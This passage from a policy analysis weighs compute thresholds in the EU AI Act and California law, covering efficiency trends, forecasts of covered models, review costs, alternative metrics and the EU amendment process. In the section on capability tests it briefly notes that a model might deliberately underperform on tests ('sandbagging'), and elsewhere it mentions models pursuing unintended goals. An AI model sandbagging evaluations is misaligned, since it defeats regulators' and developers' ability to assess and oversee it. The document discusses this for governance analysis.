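If each gain doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months. The study's central estimate is 8.4 months, so the compute needed for a given performance fell about 2.7-fold a year. The 95 per cent interval is about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2- to 6-fold a year, also based on 2024 research.

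These figures cover only pre-training, so they leave out gains from reasoning training and other post-training methods.

### The rate depends on the starting point

Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that methods became about 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The changes they tested explained less than a factor of 10. From other papers, they estimated that further known improvements would add less than another factor of 10. Together, these account for a gain of less than 100-fold for small models, or about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold a year for the full 22,000-fold gain.

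Most of the difference seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. An influential scaling law from 2020 had led developers to use too little data for the size of their models, and in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Together the two changes make up 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct for 2023-sized training runs.

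The estimated rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the reference model. For 2017 to 2023, the study accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over an LSTM, or nearly 4-fold a year. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 352, so the gain over an early transformer is only about 10-fold, or 1.5-fold a year.

The slower rate may be more relevant to the EU threshold, because leading language models already used transformers when legislators chose 10^25 in 2023. But it probably understates recent progress, because the reconstruction leaves out better training data, which might contribute a factor of up to 3, and everything developers have since gained from post-training. A new architecture could also bring another large jump.

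Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that growing budgets drive much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress. If a method helps more at larger scales, its measured benefit rises each year simply because developers train larger models. They cite Whitfill (2025), who argues that correcting for this kind of link between scale and efficiency could cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, leaving a gain of roughly 2-fold a year. The older data cannot settle the question, because Ho and colleagues also tried letting the exponents in their equation vary, and those versions fitted almost as well.

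*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places models on a single capability scale using their results on many benchmarks, then estimates how quickly capability has risen among models trained with similar amounts of compute. The estimates range from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. That sixteenfold range is too wide to support a precise rule for adjusting a threshold.

### Why prices are a poor guide

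According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That suggests much faster progress, but this inference cost falls when chips get cheaper or when companies run their models more efficiently, and neither reduces the number of operations needed for training.

Developers can also reduce the compute needed for each answer by training a smaller model on more text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 operations, and so does training one with 10 billion parameters on 100 trillion tokens. The smaller model needs only a tenth as many operations to generate each token, so if the two perform equally well, compute per answer falls tenfold while training compute stays the same.

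### Larger training runs

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 4- to 6-fold), according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. For a broader set of 428 notable models released since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.7-fold a year (interval 4.3 to 5.2).

Comparing two models gives a simple check. GPT-3, released in May 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, more than any earlier model in the data. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. That is 1,600 times as many in just over five years, which works out to 4.2-fold growth a year.

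Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has recently risen about 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the 5-fold annual growth in compute.

Growth in training compute may slow. Frontier training runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that they will reach about nine months around 2027, after which lengthening them further will stop making economic sense. Better chips and methods arrive during a long run, so at some point a developer does better to start later. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

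Chip supply is another limit. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster, partly because they have taken a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI points out that once these developers use most of the world's supply, their growth will depend more directly on total production.

The largest known training run may already have fallen below the trend. In September 2026, more than a year after its release, Grok 4 still held the record for training compute in Epoch AI's data. Had the record grown 5-fold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Either no developer has done a run that large, or developers have not disclosed enough for anyone to identify one.

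*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes how leading companies have put large amounts of compute into experiments to find better training methods before committing to a long training run. Grok 4 was not clearly better than models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, which the article describes as smaller.

### A five-year example

Suppose methods improve 3-fold a year and the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year. Both rates are within the ranges above, but they are not forecasts.

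After five years, a capability that once needed 10^25 operations would need

10^25 ÷ 3^5 = 10^25 ÷ 243 ≈ 4 × 10^22

Over the same period, the largest training run would grow by a factor of about 1,800 (4.5^5). By comparison, methane's GWP100 rose by a third between the IPCC's 1996 and 2013 reports.

At 40 per cent utilisation, a developer would need about 9,600 H100 chips to perform 10^25 operations in a month, but only 40 to perform 4 × 10^22. The smaller run would fall below even the 10^23 figure that the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. A regulator relying on compute alone would overlook a model as capable as one legally presumed to pose systemic risk five years earlier.

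The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress.

| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after five years, starting from 10^25 | Time for the compute needed to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 5.7 years |
| 2-fold | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.1 × 10^22 | 2.1 years |
| 5-fold | 3.2 × 10^21 | 1.4 years |

If gains are smaller for small training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the developer with 40 chips would also need more compute than the 3-fold row shows.

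The growth of training runs is less uncertain. At 4.5-fold a year, the largest run grows tenfold in about 18 months, and even at 3.6-fold it takes less than two years. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, about twice the threshold the EU later set. Grok 4 used 50 times the threshold.

### Forecasts of how many models cross each threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed the thresholds by the end of 2028. It projects the total compute developers will use for training each year, then divides it among models of different sizes according to the pattern in past data.

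The median forecast is a cumulative total of 165 models above 10^25 operations, with a 90 per cent range of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26, with a range of 45 to 148. Only 14 to 16 new models a year are forecast to be within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, because that limit rises as the largest run grows.

The table compares their medians with the number of models for which Epoch AI had a compute estimate at or above each threshold.

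| Date | 10^25 or more | 10^26 or more | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 | Count |
| End of 2024 | 16 | 0 | Count |
| September 2025 | 23 | 3 | Count |
| End of 2026 | 77 | 24 | Median forecast |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 | Median forecast |

According to these forecasts, about as many models will exceed 10^26 at the end of 2028 as exceed 10^25 at the end of 2026. Raising the threshold tenfold would therefore keep the number of covered models below that level for only about two more years.

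Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because better methods make it hard to use compute to track a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's count of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had passed 20 when the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

A second forecast gives similar numbers. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates the future size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then draws the remaining models from the historical distribution of compute. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The 2027 figure falls to about 10 if investment stalls and rises to about 80 if it booms. Both forecasts extend past trends in AI development, so they are not independent evidence.

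### Checking the forecasts

Epoch AI also keeps a longer list of 33 models that it believes exceed 10^25, including some whose compute it cannot estimate. The list stops in mid-2025. Adding Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which came out later that year, brings the total to 35.

Kumar and Manning's median of 77 would be right only if developers had released another 42 such models in the following 15 months, or nearly three a month. That is much faster than in 2024, when Epoch AI's table gained 12 models. That pace would fit Bertuzzi's news report in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross the threshold, but the report gave a forecast rather than a count.

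The forecast of 24 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026 looks harder to meet. By September 2025, only Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had estimates above that level, although the longer list speculatively adds Claude Opus 4. Meeting the forecast would take at least 20 more. Companies that get better results from post-training a smaller base model have less reason to do training runs this large.

The number of models near the frontier has also been less steady than the forecast of 14 to 16 a year. In Epoch AI's table, about 20 models released in 2024 used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run at the time. Only four did so in the first nine months of 2025. Grok 3 used 3.5 × 10^26 operations, seven times as many as any earlier model in the table, which raised the one-tenth cutoff sevenfold. A single company can therefore change which models count as near the frontier when the cutoff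 is a fixed fraction of the largest run.

### Models with undisclosed compute

Developers have become more secretive about their largest models, which makes every recent count uncertain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the length of training for several of their most compute-intensive models. Outsiders need such details to calculate training compute. AI companies' average score on a broader index of openness also fell, from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

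Only nine of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have what it calls high-precision estimates. Eight have no estimate at all, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI includes these eight because of their performance and their developers' computing resources. Estimates are missing more often for recent models, including five of the 12 released in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI names another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but that it cannot confidently rule out.

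Missing data also affect broader counts. Of the 70 notable base models released in 2023, Epoch AI had a compute figure for only 44.

When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI often estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, based on how much compute such scores normally require. In a check on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but its training used only 10^24. The method overestimates compute for efficiently trained models, and the error grows as training methods improve. Epoch AI does not use it for reasoning models, because their scores also depend on how much computation they do when answering.

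Such errors can move a model across a threshold. Epoch AI's longer list estimates GPT-4.5's training compute at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, below the California threshold, while its table of notable models puts it at 2.1 × 10^26, about twice the threshold. Inflection-2.5 is listed at 10^25 in the longer list but at 8 × 10^24 in the table, just below the EU threshold.

Developers must notify the European Commission when a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, so the Commission should be able to count such models more accurately than outside researchers can.

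## What would make a compute threshold cost-effective?

A compute threshold is cost-effective if it sends dangerous models to review without sending too many harmless ones. The best threshold depends on what a review costs, how much harm it prevents, and how many dangerous models fall above and below the threshold. The term means something different in climate policy, where a metric helps polluters find the cheapest way to meet a shared target.

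### No market in FLOP

Polluters can trade emission cuts under a common climate metric, but developers cannot trade compute. If one developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26, no other developer gains the right to train a larger one. EU and California law set no limit on the total compute developers use. The extra cost of using GWP100 to meet a temperature target therefore has no equivalent in AI law.

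Christoph (2026) proposes such a market in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would cap the total compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, auction permits and let developers trade them. The number of permits a developer needed would also depend on a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations. Suppose the multiplier is 0.5 for a developer with strong safeguards and 2 for one with weak safeguards. For a run of 10^26 operations, the first developer would need permits for 5 × 10^25 operations and the second would need permits for 2 × 10^26. The second developer could save money by improving its safeguards, or sell its permits to the first, which could do four times as much training with them.

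Cost-effectiveness would then mean what it means in climate policy. The multiplier would be a conversion factor, and a mistake in it would direct compute to the wrong developers. But the regulator would have to choose a cap, and nobody knows how to derive one from an acceptable level of risk. A cap on total compute would also count ten runs of 10^25 operations the same as one run of 10^26, although the single large run is more likely to produce new abilities.

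Christoph himself makes the comparison with carbon markets but warns against taking it too far, because "Compute is not harm". Developers might also split up their training to avoid needing permits. The EU's carbon market initially had too many permits, and their price crashed before regulators tightened the cap. Emissions under the scheme have since fallen by about 47 per cent.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose tradable allowances for inference only, to save energy and help smaller companies compete. They reject a general cap on training as harsh and unrealistic. In their model, each operation costs a company an amount a, and a permit price b raises this to a + b. The number of operations the company chooses to run then falls from

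(k ÷ a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra operations improve performance. If k is 1 and the permit price equals the existing cost, use falls by 29 per cent. This result assumes a fixed allowance. Under the actual proposal, companies that run more operations would receive more free allowances, which weakens the incentive to cut back. Either way, the scheme would not help a regulator find dangerous models.

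### Reviews and misses

The thresholds now in force only sort models for scrutiny, so their cost has two parts:

total cost = (models reviewed × cost of a review) + (dangerous models missed × expected harm from each)

The cost of a review includes the regulator's staff time and the developer's testing, paperwork and delay. The expected harm is the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability.

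The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. R is the cost of a review and H is the expected harm from a missed model.

| Threshold | Models reviewed | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 40 | 1 | 40R + H |
| 10^26 | 10 | 2 | 10R + 2H |

The lower threshold requires 30 more reviews and catches one more dangerous model. It is cheaper only if missing a dangerous model costs more than 30 reviews (H > 30R).

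Suppose the lower threshold adds 30 reviews at $2 million each, or $60 million in total, and covers one dangerous model that the higher threshold would miss. If that model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage, its expected harm is $100 million, which favours the lower threshold. But if reviewers would find and fix the danger only half the time, the extra reviews would prevent $50 million of harm on average, which is less than they cost, so the higher threshold would be cheaper.

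The break-even point also rises as the number of models grows. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26. If only one of the 53 models between those thresholds were dangerous, missing it would have to cost more than reviewing all 53 to justify the lower threshold.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, and estimates of H could easily differ a thousandfold. The formula is still useful because it shows what people disagree about. People who think a missed model could help start a pandemic will want a low threshold even if reviews are expensive, while those who think the models between the two lines are mostly last year's products, with well-known abilities, will consider the 30 reviews a waste.

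Erben and colleagues lean towards the second view. They recommend a threshold of 10^26 because 10^25 captures previous-generation models that probably do not pose systemic risk. They would weigh the risks the law is meant to address against the regulator's resources and the costs to developers. The regulator's resources matter even with ample funding, because experts are scarce. A team that can do 20 thorough reviews would have to halve the effort on each to cover 40 models, and might find fewer dangers than if it concentrated on ten of them.

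A threshold can also be set above every existing model, as the 10^26 threshold in the revoked US order was when President Biden signed it. It then triggers no reviews until someone trains a model that exceeds it, and that model's abilities will be especially hard to predict. Heim and Koessler consider such models the most important ones to include. A threshold well below the frontier gives a margin of safety but triggers many more needless reviews.

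Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas a better metric can reduce both. Suppose a new measure picked out 12 models for review and missed only one dangerous model. Compared with the 10^25 threshold, it would save 28 reviews without missing any more dangerous models. It would be worth adopting if measuring every candidate model cost less than those 28 reviews. With 240 candidates, each measurement would have to cost less than about 12 per cent of a review. Compute easily meets this kind of cost limit because developers already have to calculate it to plan and budget for a training run.

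### Why compute comes first

Heim and Koessler list low cost as one of six advantages of training compute. They also claim that it is linked to risk, can be known in advance, can be checked from outside, and is hard to evade. With a given training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model, but it could lower a test score without making the model less capable.

The last argument is that compute tracks a developer's ability to pay. At an optimistic rental price, the computing is estimated to cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26. A company that can afford such a run can usually also afford a review, while most universities and start-ups fall below the threshold.

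*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, gives a similar list and adds a reason to look at the largest models first. Early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how tests are scored, but the article argues that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter, since a sum is either right or wrong. If dangerous abilities can appear the same way, a regulator needs to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what they can do.

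Some of these advantages are smaller in practice. Erben and colleagues think developers usually can't be certain that a model will cross the threshold until one to three weeks before the main training run begins. That may be enough time to check the computers' security, but the model can't be tested because it hasn't been trained yet. Outside checks also depend on cloud companies, which may be unwilling to share customer information. Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements.

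Because compute is only a first filter, Heim and Koessler want it to trigger light duties, mainly notification and testing. Developers should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a fuller assessment.

The error-cost formula shows why this saves money. Suppose the first check costs a tenth of a full review and sends one model in five on to a full review. At the lower threshold, which covers 40 models, the first checks cost as much as four full reviews and lead to eight more, for a total of 12. At the higher threshold, which covers ten models, the total is three. Lowering the threshold therefore adds the cost of nine full reviews instead of 30, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than nine reviews. This assumes that the first check does not clear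 a dangerous model by mistake.

Compute is a poor guide to many other AI risks, and Heim and Koessler would not use it for them. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends largely on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe copyright.

### Testing the alternatives

Heim and Koessler compared training compute with ten other measures. The table shows their ratings for five of the 11. These ratings, which they describe as a first pass, are judgements rather than measurements.

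| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Estimates of risk | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

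Of these indicators, compute has the weakest general link with risk. It still works well as a first filter because the better indicators are harder to measure or become available too late.

Capability tests come closer to measuring what regulators want to know. But a poor result may only mean that the testers asked the wrong questions, and small changes in a question's wording can alter the score. Companies can choose favourable tests, and either a company or a model might deliberately lower the score, which researchers call sandbagging.

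One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying models as capable as the most advanced by combining scores from many benchmarks. It uses principal components analysis, a statistical method that condenses many related scores into a few underlying ones. This makes the result less sensitive to a flaw in any single test. However, a summary of general ability can miss a model that is unremarkable except for one dangerous skill.

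As a cheaper use of test scores, Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared compute. Such a model may come from an undeclared training run or an unusually efficient method, and a regulator would want to know about either.

**The number of users** indicates how many people a failure could affect. The EU's Digital Services Act already sets a threshold for online platforms at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Heim and Koessler think user numbers are a good guide to accidents and, to some extent, misuse. They are a poor guide to the risk from a model that criminals steal before release or that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

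Another Joint Research Centre study examines this criterion, which it calls reach. According to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*, the study acknowledges that using reach could bring more providers under regulation and would require regulators to become experts in problems such as bias and misinformation. The added reviews would therefore mainly serve to prevent a different kind of harm. That may be worthwhile, but the benefit counts towards cost-effectiveness only if the law is meant to address such harm.

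**Training cost in dollars** is easy for the public to understand. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, included a $100 million threshold. But two developers can pay different prices for the same computing, and one that owns its chips has to decide how much of their purchase price to assign to each model. The total also depends on which costs count. For example, the final training run was only a small part of what Thomson Reuters spent on its model. AI chips' performance per dollar has also recently risen about 1.5-fold a year, and at that rate $100 million would buy more than twice as many operations after two years.

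*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a 2025 industry submission that criticizes the EU threshold, still calls compute the most appropriate numerical proxy for now, though an imperfect one. It considers the amount of investment even further removed from capability, and the amount of training data less reliable because quality matters more than volume.

### Regulating companies instead of models

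A company can create risks that can't be detected from any single model's compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole organisation, including its computer systems, hardware and management. An unreleased model can still cause harm, for example if somebody steals it or it misbehaves while doing internal work. The paper also notes that AI systems change constantly, so an accurate finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks.

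Company reviews could also be cheaper. If the 40 models above 10^25 come from ten companies, and reviewing a company costs three times as much as reviewing a model, then reviewing all ten companies would cost as much as 30 model reviews instead of 40. These reviews might also catch the dangerous model that the compute threshold missed, if it is a small one from one of the ten companies, perhaps made by distillation. They would still miss it if it came from a start-up outside the group.

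The regulator then needs a way to choose the companies. Revenue is easy to find in a company's accounts, but a new laboratory can train a powerful model before it sells anything. A revenue threshold on its own would also catch large banks and retailers that are only experimenting with AI. The number of employees is a worse measure, because some leading AI developers have small workforces compared with established companies.

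Spending on AI research would be a better guide because it would include the cost of experiments, helper models and other work that the legal count of training compute leaves out. But companies can classify their spending in different ways, and an outsider cannot check it as easily as the number of chips in a data centre.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. Governments would license private bodies to set safety and security standards and certify the developers that meet them. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits but lose it if they broke the rules. This avoids choosing a threshold, but the companies that join may not be the ones that most need scrutiny. Ball expects competition among the private bodies to keep rules simple and encourage better methods. It could also let developers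 choose the most lenient body, so the scheme would rely heavily on government oversight of those bodies.

### When several criteria are better than one

Lawmakers can cover a model if it meets either of two criteria, or only if it meets both. Requiring both means the regulator reviews fewer models but misses more dangerous ones. California requires safety frameworks only from developers that exceed both its compute threshold and its revenue threshold.

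A second criterion is most useful if it catches models that the first one misses. In the earlier example, a threshold of 10^26 led to ten reviews and two misses. Suppose the regulator also reviews any smaller model that does exceptionally well on a few inexpensive tests, which adds five reviews and catches one of the two missed models. The total becomes 15R + H, plus the cost of the tests. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would catch just as many dangerous models but take 40 reviews. Adding a dollar threshold would achieve much less, because most expensive training runs also use a lot of compute.

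Timing is another reason to use several criteria. Compute is the only one of these measures that a developer can reliably calculate before training, so a duty to secure the computers during training has to depend on compute or on something about the company. Once a model exists, capability tests can determine which safeguards it needs before release. After release, user numbers can justify monitoring a model that has become unexpectedly popular. Heim and Koessler similarly suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used.

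The industry submission proposes capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. If developers could choose either measure, a model would be covered only if it exceeded both limits. Some harmless models would avoid review, but a dangerous model could also avoid it if either measure understated its risk. A safer version would release a model from further duties only after the regulator had examined its test results.

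### Is compute too blunt?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from a language model developer, correctly objects that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. The evidence on individual skills supports this. But a threshold used as a first filter only requires dangerous models to be more common above it than below it.

Suppose five of the 240 models in the earlier example are dangerous, and four of those five are among the 40 models above 10^25. Reviewing a sixth of the models would then cover four-fifths of the dangerous ones. If compute were unrelated to danger, reviewing 40 models would cover fewer than one of the five on average. The threshold can therefore be useful even if compute is only loosely related to danger, though it becomes less useful as the relationship weakens.

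*Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, warns that rules based on training compute may lock in particular technologies and business models. Heim and Koessler's partial remedy is for the EU to count operations of every kind, not just floating-point ones. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that any definition of what counts encourages designs that follow the letter of the rule while avoiding its purpose. Capability tests have an advantage here because they do not depend on how the developer made the model.

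The industry submission also argues that a fixed threshold can discourage safety work. Suppose a developer has used 9.99 × 10^24 operations to train a model and wants to use another 2 × 10^22 to train it to refuse dangerous requests. The total would be 1.001 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold, so the developer might skip the extra training. Lawmakers could leave safety training out of the count, but developers would be tempted to describe ordinary training as safety work. Keeping the first duties light is more reliable, because a developer has little reason to avoid the threshold if crossing it leads only to a notification and some tests.

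## Who can change the compute thresholds in force, and have they?

The European Commission can change the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without a new law, while only the state Legislature can change California's threshold of 10^26. Neither threshold appears to have changed as of early December 2026. EU governments have argued about an update since at least mid-2025, and California's first official recommendations are due on 1 January 2027.

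| Rule | Compute threshold | Who can change the number | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission, "when necessary", unless Parliament or the member states object | No change found |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The Legislature, after yearly recommendations | No change; first recommendations due 1 January 2027 |
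| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26, with a similar revenue test | The state legislature | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26, with further conditions | The government, by presidential decree | In force since January 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | The Secretary of Commerce, as needed | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26, rising with the best open-weight model | Partly automatic | Abandoned in May 2025 |

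### How the EU's presumption works

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute affects the classification by shifting the burden of proof. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that it has these capabilities, and the provider must show that it is an exception. Below that threshold, the Commission normally has to show that the model belongs in the category.

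In its questions and answers on general-purpose models, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. Much of the dispute over the compute threshold arises because this definition changes as the most advanced models improve, while the threshold stays the same.

Article 52 sets out the procedure, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, reproduces it in full. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model's specific characteristics mean the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. If the arguments are too weak, the Commission must reject them and the model stays in the category.

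The provider has to base its case on what the model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). For example, a company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model that translates between 200 languages but reasons poorly would have a reasonable case. A company whose model matches the leading models on most tests would not, even if hardly anyone used it.

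This right of rebuttal could make up for an outdated threshold, but slowly. If 50 of the 77 models that Kumar and Manning forecast above 10^25 were well behind the leading models and every provider objected, the Commission would have to judge 50 sets of arguments. Raising the threshold could exempt many of the same models at once.

### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise on enforcement. The criteria, listed in Annex XIII of the Act, include a model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Commission says in its FAQ that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. These features don't necessarily add much to training compute.

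Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can change the annex, including this number, by the same kind of legal act it would use to change the compute threshold.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A model can therefore lose its designation as newer models surpass it, but each model needs its own request.

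### What the Commission can change by itself

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission change specified parts of a law. The Commission consults experts from the member states before adopting the act. Parliament and the Council, where national ministers meet, then have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. The act takes effect unless a majority of Parliament's members or a qualified majority of governments in the Council objects.

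In the EU, a change therefore takes effect if nobody objects, whereas in the UN climate talks a minority can keep an old metric in place. France and Germany could not block a new compute threshold on their own, nor could they force the Commission to propose one.

The phrase "when necessary" is the weak point because the Article sets no date for a review and no test of necessity, though it names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. According to the FAQ, the Act requires the Commission to review the list of high-risk uses of AI every year, but only allows it to adapt the compute threshold. Kyoto's negotiators did have a date by which to start assessing the climate metric, but they postponed the assessment.

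The Commission also has less visible ways to change how many models the threshold covers, because it influences how compute is counted. It can amend its guidelines on what counts as training compute without asking Parliament or the Council. Suppose a model took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, of which 3 × 10^24 were used to generate private synthetic data. If the guidelines stopped counting those operations, the model's total would fall to 9 × 10^24 and its provider could treat it as below the threshold. The Act separately lets the Commission set, by delegated act, how developers calculate the compute they report in their technical documentation. Using that power would be more like revising a GWP than changing an emissions target.

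### The dispute over 10^25

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted the threshold raised to ease the burden on their own companies. France is home to Mistral, the EU's best-known developer of large language models. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already contains such a mechanism, so they presumably wanted a clearer or easier one.

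The members of this unusual alliance may have wanted different thresholds. A government that wants to protect a national company wants the new threshold to be above the training compute of that company's largest model. A safety researcher is more likely to care whether the regulator still knows about every dangerous model, and might accept a higher threshold only if the regulator could reliably designate dangerous models below it.

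The Commission planned to brief the member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the threshold question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law. A practical argument for this was that the simplification package, unlike a delegated act, needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council. The separation also left the threshold without a legislative deadline.

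By February 2026 the Commission had "de-prioritised" some items, including its review of the systemic-risk criteria, though it was unclear whether this meant putting them off beyond 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the Commission's internal list of priorities for the year, which the news service MLex had seen. The top priority was the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including safeguards and fines.

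Revising the threshold before the criteria for designation is awkward. If the threshold rises, the criteria become the main way to catch a dangerous model whose training compute falls between the old threshold and the new one. A regulator that left the criteria for later would rely even more heavily on compute.

In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market while remaining predictable. The February and April reports are compatible, since a review can leave the threshold unchanged. Predictability matters because a developer that starts a three-month training run needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes. It may already have hired staff and arranged testing on the assumption that the threshold would not change.

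### What has happened since April 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the compute threshold in Article 51 at 10^25 floating-point operations. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly postponed the rules on high-risk systems, moved some supervision to the Commission and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, based on the law as it stood on 27 July, flags passages that the omnibus added or changed, and it flags none in Article 51. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text also shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

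The Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold since then. If it adopted one in December 2026, the objection period would normally delay the new threshold until at least March 2027. Legal difficulty does not explain the wait, since the omnibus, a full legislative amendment, went from proposal to signed law in about eight months, and a delegated act could have gone through in less time.

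Enforcement has started with the old compute threshold. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that deals with AI, has sole authority to enforce the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, so the AI Office must have a working view of which providers belong in that group.

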